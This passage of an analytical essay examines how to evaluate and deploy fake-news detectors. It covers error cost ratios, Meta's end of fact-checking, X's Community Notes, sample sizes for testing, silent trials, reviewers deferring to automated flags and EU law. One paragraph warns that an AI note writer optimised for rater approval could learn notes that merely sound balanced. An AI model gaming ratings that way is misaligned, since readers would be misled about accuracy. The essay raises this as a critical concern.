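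Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people act on them. This is good advice for detectors, and it is the best argument for calibrated scores, because it lets the developer supply $p$ and the operator supply the costs. Rudner had already replied that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is right. His reply seems a little hasty, because being slightly wrong about a probability usually matters less than being wrong about a verdict.

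Heather Douglas made a stronger case in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at choices that scientists make well before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, from research on dioxin, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat liver. Calling a borderline slide a tumour makes a false alarm more likely and a miss less likely. Benchmark makers face the same choice when they decide whether "half true" counts as false. Their decision affects the score before an operator picks a threshold, so Jeffrey's division of labour only partly works.

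Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence is enough but not to count as evidence, a restriction meant to answer the common worry that letting values in will let people believe what they like. Under this rule, a platform may want more certainty before it flags a political story than a celebrity rumour, but it must not treat a story as more likely to be false because the story would be inconvenient if true.

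It is still unclear whose values should set the cost ratio between the two errors. Neither a developer nor a platform's managers have any special standing to decide how much true political news the public should lose in exchange for fewer hoaxes. Their lack of standing is a reason to publish the ratio they use, since a detector implies one even if nobody states it.

### Speech first or harm first

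People who put speech first think that wrongly suppressing a true statement is much worse than letting a false one circulate. John Stuart Mill's version, in *On Liberty* (1859), is that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." In 2012, when the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote: "The remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true." (The ruling limits governments, not private platforms.)

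The best argument for giving more weight to false positives is that the labels themselves can be wrong. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the coronavirus was man-made, and in May it stopped, as investigators took the possibility more seriously. A detector with perfect accuracy against the February labels would have removed every one of those posts. The false positive rate doesn't include such errors until someone changes the label, and they tend to affect people who disagree with the authorities.

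The harm-first view treats a miss as the worse error because a platform can restore a wrongly removed post but can't reverse a death. In a 2021 advisory, Vivek Murthy, then the US surgeon general, called health misinformation "a serious threat to public health" and argued that it had led people to refuse vaccines and masks. It is true that a death can't be reversed, but people who needed the information in a removed post may also have been hurt before it was restored.

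Each side's ratio has consequences that are hard to accept. At 1:10, an operator has to accept up to ten wrong flags for each extra false story caught, which is very hard to defend for automatic removal. At 10:1, an operator lets through stories that are 90% likely to be false, including fake cures. Labels add speech, which is Kennedy's remedy, so people who put speech first have a reason to tolerate them. Both camps could therefore agree on a low threshold for review and a high one for removal. People who regard silencing a true statement as a violation of rights won't accept any finite ratio for removal, so expected cost is the wrong tool for them.

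Public opinion, at least in the United States, leans towards preventing harm over protecting free speech when a post is clearly false. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) asked 2,564 Americans whether they would remove hypothetical posts. Respondents chose removal in 58% of cases for climate change denial, 66% for anti-vaccination claims, 69% for election denial and 71% for Holocaust denial. They were more willing to remove a post if it had severe consequences or came from a repeat offender. Republicans were consistently less willing than Democrats to remove posts.

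But participants in the experiment were told that the posts were false. Under the expected-cost rule, $p=1$ justifies removal at any finite cost ratio, as long as removal prevents some harm. The answers therefore show how people weigh harm against speech when there is no risk of a mistake. They don't show how many true posts the majority would accept removing by mistake, which is the information needed to set a threshold.

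#### The case for worrying about trust in true news

Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (2022) that the usual priorities are the wrong way round. Their model scores an information environment by how much reliable news people accept, minus how much misinformation they accept. If $\pi$ is the share of news that is false, and people accept a share $a$ of reliable items and $b$ of false ones,

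$$\text{score} = (1-\pi)\,a - \pi\,b.$$

Suppose that 5% of news is false, and that people accept 60% of reliable items and 30% of false ones. Ending all belief in false news would raise the score by $0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.015$. Persuading people to accept 61.6% of reliable news instead of 60% would raise it as much. A detector that lowered acceptance of reliable news by 1.6 percentage points would therefore cancel the benefit of ending all belief in false news.

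The conclusion depends heavily on the prevalence of false news. If a quarter of the items were false, as in the TikTok sample from October 2025, it would take a 10-point rise in acceptance of reliable news to match ending all belief in false news. The model also gives every item the same weight, so believing a fake cure counts as much as doubting a football result. This is again a 1:1 cost ratio, which the harm-first camp would reject. Measures to raise trust in reliable news might also raise trust in false news, and the model's estimate of their benefit depends on what it assumes about this. Still, the argument is sound for ordinary stories at low prevalence, and a detector would mostly be used under those conditions.

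### Meta's choice

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. Since 2016, independent fact-checkers had rated posts, and Meta had labelled those rated false and shown them to fewer people. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that "a program intended to inform too often became a tool to censor."

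Kaplan also said that in December 2024 Meta removed millions of items a day, less than 1% of everything people posted, and he thought one or two in every ten of these removals might have been mistakes. Compared with doing nothing, removals at the resulting 80% precision do more good than harm if a wrong removal does less than four times the harm that a right one prevents. At 90% precision, the limit is nine times. Someone who puts free speech first could easily think that a wrong removal does more harm than these limits allow.

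However, the figures don't apply to fact-checking, because they cover removals under all of Meta's rules and fact-checkers didn't remove anything. Meta gave no error rate for the fact-checks, so its own numbers can't show whether ending them was a good trade.

In a less noticed part of the announcement, Meta said its automated systems would need much higher confidence before taking a post down, and would look proactively only for illegal material and the most severe violations. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, called this a trade-off, saying Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but would wrongly take down fewer innocent people's posts.

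Meta's later reports fit that description. Meta said that its enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Meanwhile, the share of Facebook views that went to bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and the share that went to violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta put the precision of its removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. That is only modestly better than Kaplan's 80% to 90%, which suggests that much of the fall in mistakes came from removing less rather than judging better. None of these reports gives a prevalence for misinformation, the content the fact-checkers dealt with, so they don't show whether users saw more of it as mistakes fell.

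The replacement started small. Meta said in September 2025 that more than 70,000 contributors had written 15,000 notes, of which it had published 6%, or about 900.

### Community Notes and the price of caution

Meta modelled its notes on Community Notes, which X has run since 2021. Contributors write short notes under posts, usually to say that they are misleading, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows a note only if people who normally disagree with each other both find it helpful. The program predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

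$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n,$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the user is, and $f_u f_n$ is the part due to shared viewpoint. What remains, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness across viewpoints, and X displays the note if $i_n$ is high enough. As Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain, the calculation pulls $i_n$ towards zero when a note has few ratings. Silence is the default, which is what one would design if a wrong note seemed much worse than a missing one.

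The notes that get through are mostly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that judged 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues work for Community Notes, but the study is independent. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), however, AI-based checks disagreed with the crowd about the correctness of 14.0% of health notes that the crowd had rated helpful. An AI judge also makes mistakes, so the true error rate could well lie between 3% and 14%.

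An accurate note can still be on the wrong post. Wack and Warren looked at 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok about in early 2026 and that Grok had called true or false. By October, X was displaying a note on 7.0% of the posts Grok had called false (the recall) and 1.6% of those it had called true (the false positive rate). Both rates treat Grok's verdicts as correct. About four in five of the displayed notes were on posts Grok had called false, or 87% after leaving out notes on "true" posts that added context without disputing the main claim. Grok's own mistakes probably make the notes look worse than they are.

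So Community Notes has roughly the precision that Kaplan reported for Meta's removals, and it misses more than nine false posts in ten. Other counts of its coverage are just as low:

- Of all 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's sample, 15.6% had attracted a note of some kind, and 3.3% had one on display.
- *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found a helpful note on 6.9% of the posts that contributors had flagged, with fewer on claims that were hard to check.
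- In an older set of 437,396 notes, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that X had displayed 10.0%, and that 30.2% of those later disappeared again.

The need for agreement probably explains part of this. In Wack and Warren's sample, 20.2% of posts about politics and government had a note, but only 2.7% had one on display. That is about one in seven of the posts with notes, compared with one in three for posts about technology. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes a simulation in which the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes, while small coordinated groups could still influence which notes appeared. If that holds on the real platform, X is losing helpful notes without being fully protected against wrong ones.

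Caution also takes time. The typical displayed note in Wack and Warren's sample appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post, while Grok answered in about a minute. For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) gives a median of 6.1 to 7.1 hours before anyone writes a note and another 6.4 to 7.3 hours before the raters reach a verdict. If those delays add up to about 13 hours, and a post's audience halves every six hours, only 22% of its readers will see it after the verdict.

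Miller and colleagues cite research which found that adding a note to a post reduced later reposts by 46%. But if notes reach 7% of false posts, they reduce reposts of false posts by only about 3% overall. The real figure could be somewhat higher, because popular posts are more likely to get a note, or lower, because many notes come late.

#### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, while people still decide which ones it displays. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed per day rose 86% in the following year. In June 2026 one program, X's own Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one. But even if AI doubled the 3.3% coverage in Wack and Warren's sample, more than nine in ten questioned posts would have no displayed note.

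Independent evidence on the quality of AI-written notes is encouraging but narrow. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, while raters rejected 1.1% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human ones. The AI notes usually came later and so collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

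These all measure what raters like. The Community Writer learns from past ratings which notes people find helpful, and deletes its own notes when early ratings look poor. Helpfulness and accuracy usually go together, but a program optimised for helpfulness could learn to write notes that merely sound balanced and well sourced, much as the ISOT detectors learned to recognise Reuters articles.

*Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that contributors and programs submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous half-year, but ratings per note fell by 35%, so the total number of ratings barely changed. Contributors also often rely on the work of professional fact-checkers, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). A platform that stops paying fact-checkers and adopts notes instead may therefore lose one of the main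 sources for those notes.

X's rules also settle one side of the trade-off completely, because its code displays only notes that criticize a post. Contributors may write that a post is *not* misleading, and they wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Raters marked these notes helpful more often than the critical ones (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). X displayed none of them, so a reader who doubts a true post never sees that other people have checked it. X says it plans to change this.

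## What a detector should have to show before it is used

There is no agreed minimum score that a fake-news detector must reach before it is used. Xiao and Mayer, Verma, and Aïmeur and colleagues all recommend better ways to test or design detectors, but none of them sets a minimum. A single minimum would probably be a mistake, because the same wrong flag wastes a few minutes of a fact-checker's time in one system and hides a true story from the public in another.

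### Sorting, labelling and removal

Suppose that a detector only decides which stories fact-checkers read first, that each check takes 20 minutes, and that 1% of stories are false. Checkers who pick stories at random need about 33 hours to find one false story. With the earlier detector that is right 98% of the time, they need about one hour, so it is useful for sorting even though two-thirds of its flags are wrong. But it would flag 29,600 items in a stream of a million, and a team that can check 200 a day would reach only the highest-scoring ones. That team should ask for the precision among the top 200 items, which can be much better or worse than the precision over all flags.

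Xiao and Mayer note that platforms and commercial services increasingly leave the hard decisions to people and use programs to apply those decisions to more posts, for example by finding posts that resemble one already flagged. They think this kind of use deserves more research. Finding copies of a checked claim is much easier than judging a new one, so good results at finding copies are little evidence that a program can judge new claims.

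A simple count of beliefs doesn't support requiring stronger evidence for removal than for labelling. On the earlier rough figures, a wrong label that stays up for a day stops 22 in 100 readers from accepting a true story, and a right one stops five or six in 100 from believing a false story. For removal, the figures are 54 and 20. The ratio of harm to benefit is about 4:1 for labels and 2.7:1 for removal, so the expected-cost rule would allow removal on slightly weaker evidence.

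The case for a stricter standard depends on considerations that this count leaves out. A platform may owe honest publishers a limit on the total harm it does them, however many hoaxes it stops. Under such a limit, the platform could wrongly remove only about four true stories for every ten it could wrongly label. Removal also makes mistakes harder to discover, because readers can't complain about a story they never saw. And when the official verdict may be wrong, as with the claims about a man-made coronavirus, people find out through open argument. Someone who cares only about the number of true and false beliefs could reject these arguments, but most people who write moderation rules don't seem to think that way.

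Suppose, then, that an operator requires 20% precision for sorting, 90% for labelling and 99% for removal. These numbers are illustrations, not recommendations. For a detector with 98% recall and a stream with 1% prevalence, they imply very different tests:

| Use | Precision required | Highest acceptable false positive rate | True stories to test without a single wrong flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 20% | 1 in 25 | 75 |
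| Labelling | 90% | 1 in 900 | 2,700 |
| Removal | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Permission for one use therefore shouldn't carry over to another. Aïmeur and colleagues imagine a platform that has a detector with over 95% accuracy and ends up using it to censor political opposition in some regions. A company with no bad intent might also buy a tool to sort posts, like it, and a year later let it remove them.

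### Tests on labelled collections

Tests on labelled collections can't establish that a detector works, but they can show cheaply that it doesn't. Verma recommends six habits for anyone who uses ISOT or a similar corpus:

- Train a detector on the non-text fields alone. If it succeeds, results that include those fields mean nothing.
- Train on 1% or 2% of the articles. A near-perfect score suggests that the detector has found a shallow clue.
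- Report how many test articles also appear word for word in the training set.
- Test on topics or publishers that were absent from training.
- Separate the effect of a changed prevalence from a real loss of accuracy.
- Never treat a good validation score on familiar material as a sign that the detector will cope with unfamiliar material.

Verma's experiments with simple classifiers took about 12 minutes in total on one ordinary processor, and the larger model added about 32 minutes on a laptop's graphics chip, so computing time is no reason for a developer to skip these tests. But Verma doesn't say what score should disqualify a detector, and a detector could pass all six tests and still fail on live news.

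Verma considers splitting this corpus by date a weak test, while Xiao and Mayer put great weight on current data. Both can be right, because Verma's newer articles came from the same outlets as the older ones, whereas a test on today's news changes the outlets, topics and prevalence of fake news along with the date. A developer should therefore hold back recent articles from publishers and topics the detector has never seen, and should also test each change separately to find out which one makes the detector perform worse.

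Aïmeur and colleagues invert an existing pyramid of responsibilities for AI, which has technical performance at the base, followed by law, ethics and public benefit, so that designers first ask whether the system would serve the public. That is a sensible first question, and the choice between sorting and removal is one form of it. Their reason for inverting the pyramid is less convincing. They write that detectors often perform well and so "technical capability is no longer the primary issue", but they also warn that a detector can do well under controlled conditions and "fail catastrophically in the wild". The replications by Xiao and Mayer support the warning. An operator needs to settle the detector's purpose first, but must still find out whether it works.

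After the tests on unfamiliar material, the developer should recalculate precision for the share of false stories in the operator's own stream, and for a few shares above and below it. The next step is to check calibration where the operator will use the scores. If the operator plans to remove stories with scores above 0.99, about 99% of the live stories with such scores should be false. Most stories will have scores near zero, so average calibration over all scores can look good even when the few highest scores are badly wrong.

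### How many stories someone has to check

If a detector flags a share $F$ of true stories, the chance that it flags none of $n$ independent ones is $(1-F)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

$$F_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a detector wrongly flags none of 3,000 true stories, the statistical rule of three shows only that its rate of wrong flags is probably below 0.1%. That limit is just low enough for 90% precision when 1% of stories are fake. A single wrong flag among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and precision could then be as low as 86%.

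"Independent" is a demanding word here. Suppose the 3,000 stories come from 30 outlets, 100 from each. Stories from one outlet share a style, so a detector that wrongly flags one is more likely to flag the others. If $\rho$ is the correlation between errors within an outlet and $m$ the number of stories from each, the sample is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 stories provide about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If 30 randomly chosen outlets show no serious problem, nearly one in ten of all outlets could still have one. Checking ten stories from each of 300 outlets would take the same amount of work as checking 100 from each of 30, and would give much better evidence.

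Misses are harder to find. In the million-item example, the detector passed 970,400 items, 200 of them false. Checkers would have to check about 4,850 unflagged items to find one miss on average, and a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing none. To be 95% sure of finding at least one, they would have to check about 14,500.

An operator who only wants to show that recall is at least 90% could check 10,000 unflagged items and allow up to five misses. A detector with a true recall of 98% would pass this test about 98% of the time. At five minutes an item, the checking would take more than 800 hours.

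*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) shows in simulations that checkers can estimate recall with fewer checks if they use a trained classifier's scores to divide items into groups and sample the groups at different rates. Suppose that 50,000 of the unflagged items have scores just below the threshold, and that 150 of the 200 misses are among them. A thousand checks in that group would find three misses on average, compared with 0.2 in a random sample of all unflagged items.

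The method is weakest for items with low scores. If checkers examine 3,000 of the other 920,400 items and find no false stories, that group could still contain about 920, and recall could be as low as 90%. Those stories might well include a dangerous rumour written in the style of a news agency. The method therefore saves a lot of work on borderline stories, but much less on false stories that get low scores.

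People also get worse at finding things that are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers looking for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading news isn't the same as searching a picture, but a reviewer who has passed 2,000 true stories in a row will probably not read the next one very closely. An operator can measure how many false stories reviewers miss by mixing known ones into what they read.

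### Error rates for each kind of publisher

An overall error rate can hide the fact that one outlet receives most of the wrong flags, so operators need separate rates by type of outlet, language and political leaning. This multiplies the work, since 3,000 true stories in each of the EU's 24 official languages comes to 72,000, before they are divided by outlet or politics. Most operators will have to accept looser limits on the error rate for small groups, and should publish those limits instead of an average that looks more exact.

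There is also a conflict that no amount of data removes. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper about predicting reoffending, that a classifier generally can't have equal precision and equal error rates in two groups with different prevalences. Rearranging the formula for precision $P$ gives

$$F = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times R \times \frac{1-P}{P}.$$

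If 1% of stories are false in one group of outlets and 10% in another, a detector with 80% recall and 90% precision in both groups will flag 0.09% of the true stories in the first and 0.99% in the second. Its flags are correct 90% of the time in both groups, but a true story from an honest outlet in the second group is 11 times as likely to be flagged as one from an honest outlet in the first.

If the groups are left-leaning and right-leaning sites, each side can cite a correct number to show that the detector is fair or unfair. The operator has to choose which kind of equality matters more. If the detector removes stories, limiting the false positive rate in each group seems the better choice, because wrongful removals harm true stories and their readers. This may mean a higher threshold for the group with more false stories, which will let more of them through and look to the other side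 like favouritism. If the detector only produces a list for fact-checkers, equal precision is easier to defend, since a flag is then equally likely to be right for either group.

### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the detector scores live stories as they appear, but nobody acts on the scores. This is the closest an operator can get to real use without harming anyone through a wrong flag. Measuring precision this way also takes little work, because checkers only have to look at flagged stories. To support a claim of 99% precision, they need about 300 randomly chosen flags with no mistakes, compared with 30,000 true stories in the earlier table. But a detector with a true precision of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 flags without a mistake, so an operator would do better to check more flags and allow a few errors.

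For the result to mean anything, the developer has to fix the model and threshold before the trial and save each score with the time it was given. Otherwise a detector that searches the web can score a story again a week later, after fact-checkers have written about it. Checkers should judge the stories without seeing the scores. They also need two labels for breaking news, one for what the evidence supported at the time and one for what people learned later.

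A silent trial held in a month without an election or an epidemic gives little evidence of how the detector would handle either. An operator could extend the trial until it has covered a few major events, or approve the detector only for subjects that came up. A silent trial also can't show how people will respond once flags have consequences. Xiao and Mayer want developers to ask at the start whether a malicious actor could get around the detector, and that calls for a separate test in which people rewrite false stories until the detector stops flagging them.

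A platform can still act against false stories while it collects data. Its fact-checkers can work as before and act on anything dangerous they find during the trial. The platform postpones only automatic action on flags that it doesn't yet know to be reliable.

### Monitoring after launch

A detector can get worse even if its operators change nothing, because the news changes. If it runs on a commercial language model, the supplier may also change the model. So someone has to keep checking how well the detector works.

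In a simple scheme, checkers review 100 randomly chosen flags each week from a labelling system that had 90% precision in its trial, and raise the alarm if 18 or more are wrong. If precision were still 90%, that would happen by chance in about one week in 100. If precision fell to 70%, as it did for Verma's linear detector on new topics, they would almost certainly notice in the first week. A fall to 85% would set off the alarm in only about one week in four, so the operator should also look at the running total. The operator should decide in advance how to respond to a failed check, and could return the detector to sorting stories for people to review until someone finds the cause.

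Appeals are a poor substitute for this sample. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 stories, 200 of them wrongly, and reverses 20 of those 200 removals on appeal. It might then claim an error rate of 2% when the real rate is 20%. The 2% figure leaves out small publishers who don't have the time to appeal.

The operator should also keep checking a sample of unflagged stories, especially on subjects where a missed false story could get someone hurt. If the detector is used to demote or remove stories, the operator can also delay action on a small random share of flagged stories until a person has checked them. The delay shows how far flagged stories would have spread without the detector, which can't be observed if the platform demotes or removes them all immediately. It also lets some false stories spread for longer, so dangerous ones should be exempt from the delay.

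### What human reviewers catch

Having a person approve every flag is a common remedy for an unreliable detector. It can help a great deal when the detector flags a true story, but reviewers who see only flagged stories can't catch a false story that the detector passed.

How much they help with wrong flags depends on how often they overrule the machine. The table takes the million-item example, with 9,800 right flags and 19,800 wrong ones, and assumes that reviewers approve all the right ones:

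| Share of wrong flags that reviewers reject | Wrong flags left | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 990 | 91% |
| 80% | 3,960 | 71% |
| 45% | 10,890 | 47% |
| 20% | 15,840 | 38% |

Doctors have shown similar deference to wrong suggestions, so the last two rows may not be too pessimistic for trained staff. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of the images when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, the figures were 80% and 20%. The task had more than two possible answers, so these percentages don't translate directly into rates of rejecting flags, but expertise reduced deference without ending it. Tafur and Sarkar's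 participants, who were ordinary readers, went along with about two-thirds of the wrong flags on real articles.

Reviewers can get into the habit of approving flags. A reviewer who has agreed with the last 50 flags expects to agree with the next one. Rejecting a flag usually takes more work than approving it, since the reviewer has to find evidence that the story is true. Reviewers may also get more blame for letting a hoax through than for wrongly approving a flag, because people can see the hoax but not the missing story.

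Reviewers are less likely to defer to the detector if the operator has them record their own judgement before they see its decision. This works only if the queue also contains unflagged stories, because otherwise every reviewer knows what the detector decided. The operator can measure deference by adding true stories to the queue and flagging them as fake. If reviewers approve 30 of 60 such flags, they are catching only about half of the false flags.

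Aïmeur and colleagues recommend human oversight for ambiguous and high-stakes cases, and want people to label new kinds of fake news quickly so that the detector can learn from them. They don't say what reviewers should see, how much time they should have, or how to tell whether reviewers are merely agreeing with the detector. If reviewers do defer to it, training it on their labels will reinforce its mistakes.

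### Showing readers the evidence

Another approach is to help readers judge for themselves. Sallami and Aïmeur (2026), two of the three researchers who called for more socially responsible detectors, built and tested a browser extension called Aletheia. A user enters a claim, and GPT-4 turns it into a Google search. Aletheia drops results from 1,044 websites known to be unreliable, and GPT-4 labels each remaining source as supporting the claim, refuting it or unrelated. It then gives a verdict ("real", "fake" or "not enough information"), a confidence score and an explanation. If the confidence is below 50 out of 100, or there isn't enough evidence, Aletheia searches again, up to three rounds in all. A check takes 8 to 17 seconds.

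Aletheia shows evidence along with a verdict. On 744 items from PolitiFact, it caught 83% of the fake ones and wrongly flagged 14% of the real ones. If 1% of the claims it checked were fake, only about 6% of its flags would be right. Assuming 1% is not quite fair, because people choose which claims to enter. If 40% of those claims were false, about 80% of the flags would be right. Its filter also doesn't remove fact-checks, so the program may have found some of the PolitiFact articles that the labels came from.

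Sallami and Aïmeur's results on LIAR are inconsistent. They report 87% recall for both real and fake claims, and 84% precision for fake ones. But with the 9,252 real and 3,555 fake claims they list, those recalls would give a precision of 72% for fake claims.

Their comparison with an older model is more useful than they suggest. When they replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the system caught 59% of the fake PolitiFact items and wrongly flagged only about 1% of the real ones. They treat this version as unreliable because it missed so many fakes. But if 1% of stories were fake, 37% of its flags would be correct, six times the share for the full system. A platform that labels stories might reasonably prefer the GPT-3.5 version despite its lower F1.

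The user study can't show whether Aletheia helps people judge news. The 250 participants watched a video about the extension and rated its parts, giving each an average of about 4 out of 5. They agreed most strongly that its explanations helped them understand why a story was flagged. Sallami and Aïmeur say that their usability score, 83.4 out of 100, doesn't measure how well the tool identifies fake news. People can also like an explanation and believe it when it is wrong, as happened in He, Horne and Nevo's experiment with chatbots.

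The evidence is better for a tool that leaves more of the judgement to the reader. *I Started to Actually Develop Confidence* (2026) tested a browser dashboard that makes readers more aware of bias, source quality and credibility. In a between-groups comparison of 100 participants, the dashboard helped people identify false information. But readers can also get better at that by doubting more, so a test of such a tool has to measure belief in true stories too. Ratings of source quality may also repeat the bias against small outlets that affects many detectors.

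A good trial would compare four groups of people: one without the tool, one shown only its verdict, one shown only evidence, and one shown both. It would include stories the tool gets wrong, to test whether evidence helps people resist a mistake or only makes the mistake more persuasive.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires online services to report on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy for detectors. Under Article 15 (reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*), services must also report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

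Wei and colleagues point out that "accuracy" is too vague. Taken literally, it is a poor measure when violations are rare, and the Act doesn't say which data or labels a platform should use. They argue that the Act's purpose supports reading the word as precision and recall. That would be a clear improvement, but a platform could still satisfy it by reporting one figure for all its rules combined. Suppose that 99 of every 100 automated removals are of spam, and 0.5% of those are wrong. The other is of a news story judged false, and 30% of such removals are wrong. The overall error rate would be 0.8%, and a reader of the report couldn't tell that the rate for news was so much higher.

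The precision figures that Meta published voluntarily for the third quarter of 2025 have the same limitation, and Meta gave neither the recall nor a separate rate for news. Platforms have had to collect data for a common EU template since July 2025, with the first reports in that format due in early 2026. The template makes reports easier to compare, but it doesn't fix a measure that mixes spam with journalism.

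Articles 17 and 20 matter more to a publisher whose true story has been flagged. If a service removes or demotes a post, or cuts off its income, because it considers the post illegal or against its rules, Article 17 requires it to give the person who posted it specific reasons and to say whether automated means played a part. It is less clear whether this applies to warning labels, although the European Commission's public database of such decisions has a category for labelled content. Article 20 gives people at least six months to complain, free of charge, and forbids platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone. *All DSA Articles*, an online guide to the Act, notes that Article 19 exempts micro and small platforms from most platform-specific duties, and the exemption covers these appeals.

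The right to appeal protects publishers better than readers, most of whom will have moved on to other news before an appeal succeeds. Appeals also depend on human reviewers, who may defer to the original flag even if they are as qualified as the Act requires.

The EU's separate Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) would require more, but mostly of other systems. Its strictest rules apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The list doesn't include ordinary fake-news detection, but it does include systems intended to influence an election or how people vote. A platform's misinformation filter wouldn't normally fit that description, though a government tool built to bury opposition stories before a vote might. A fact-checking chatbot must tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but that duty doesn't cover the accuracy of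 its answers.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, instructions that state that level, and human overseers who can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. A detector that removes news stories automatically could do enough harm to justify the same requirements, and a platform could adopt them without waiting for a change in the law.
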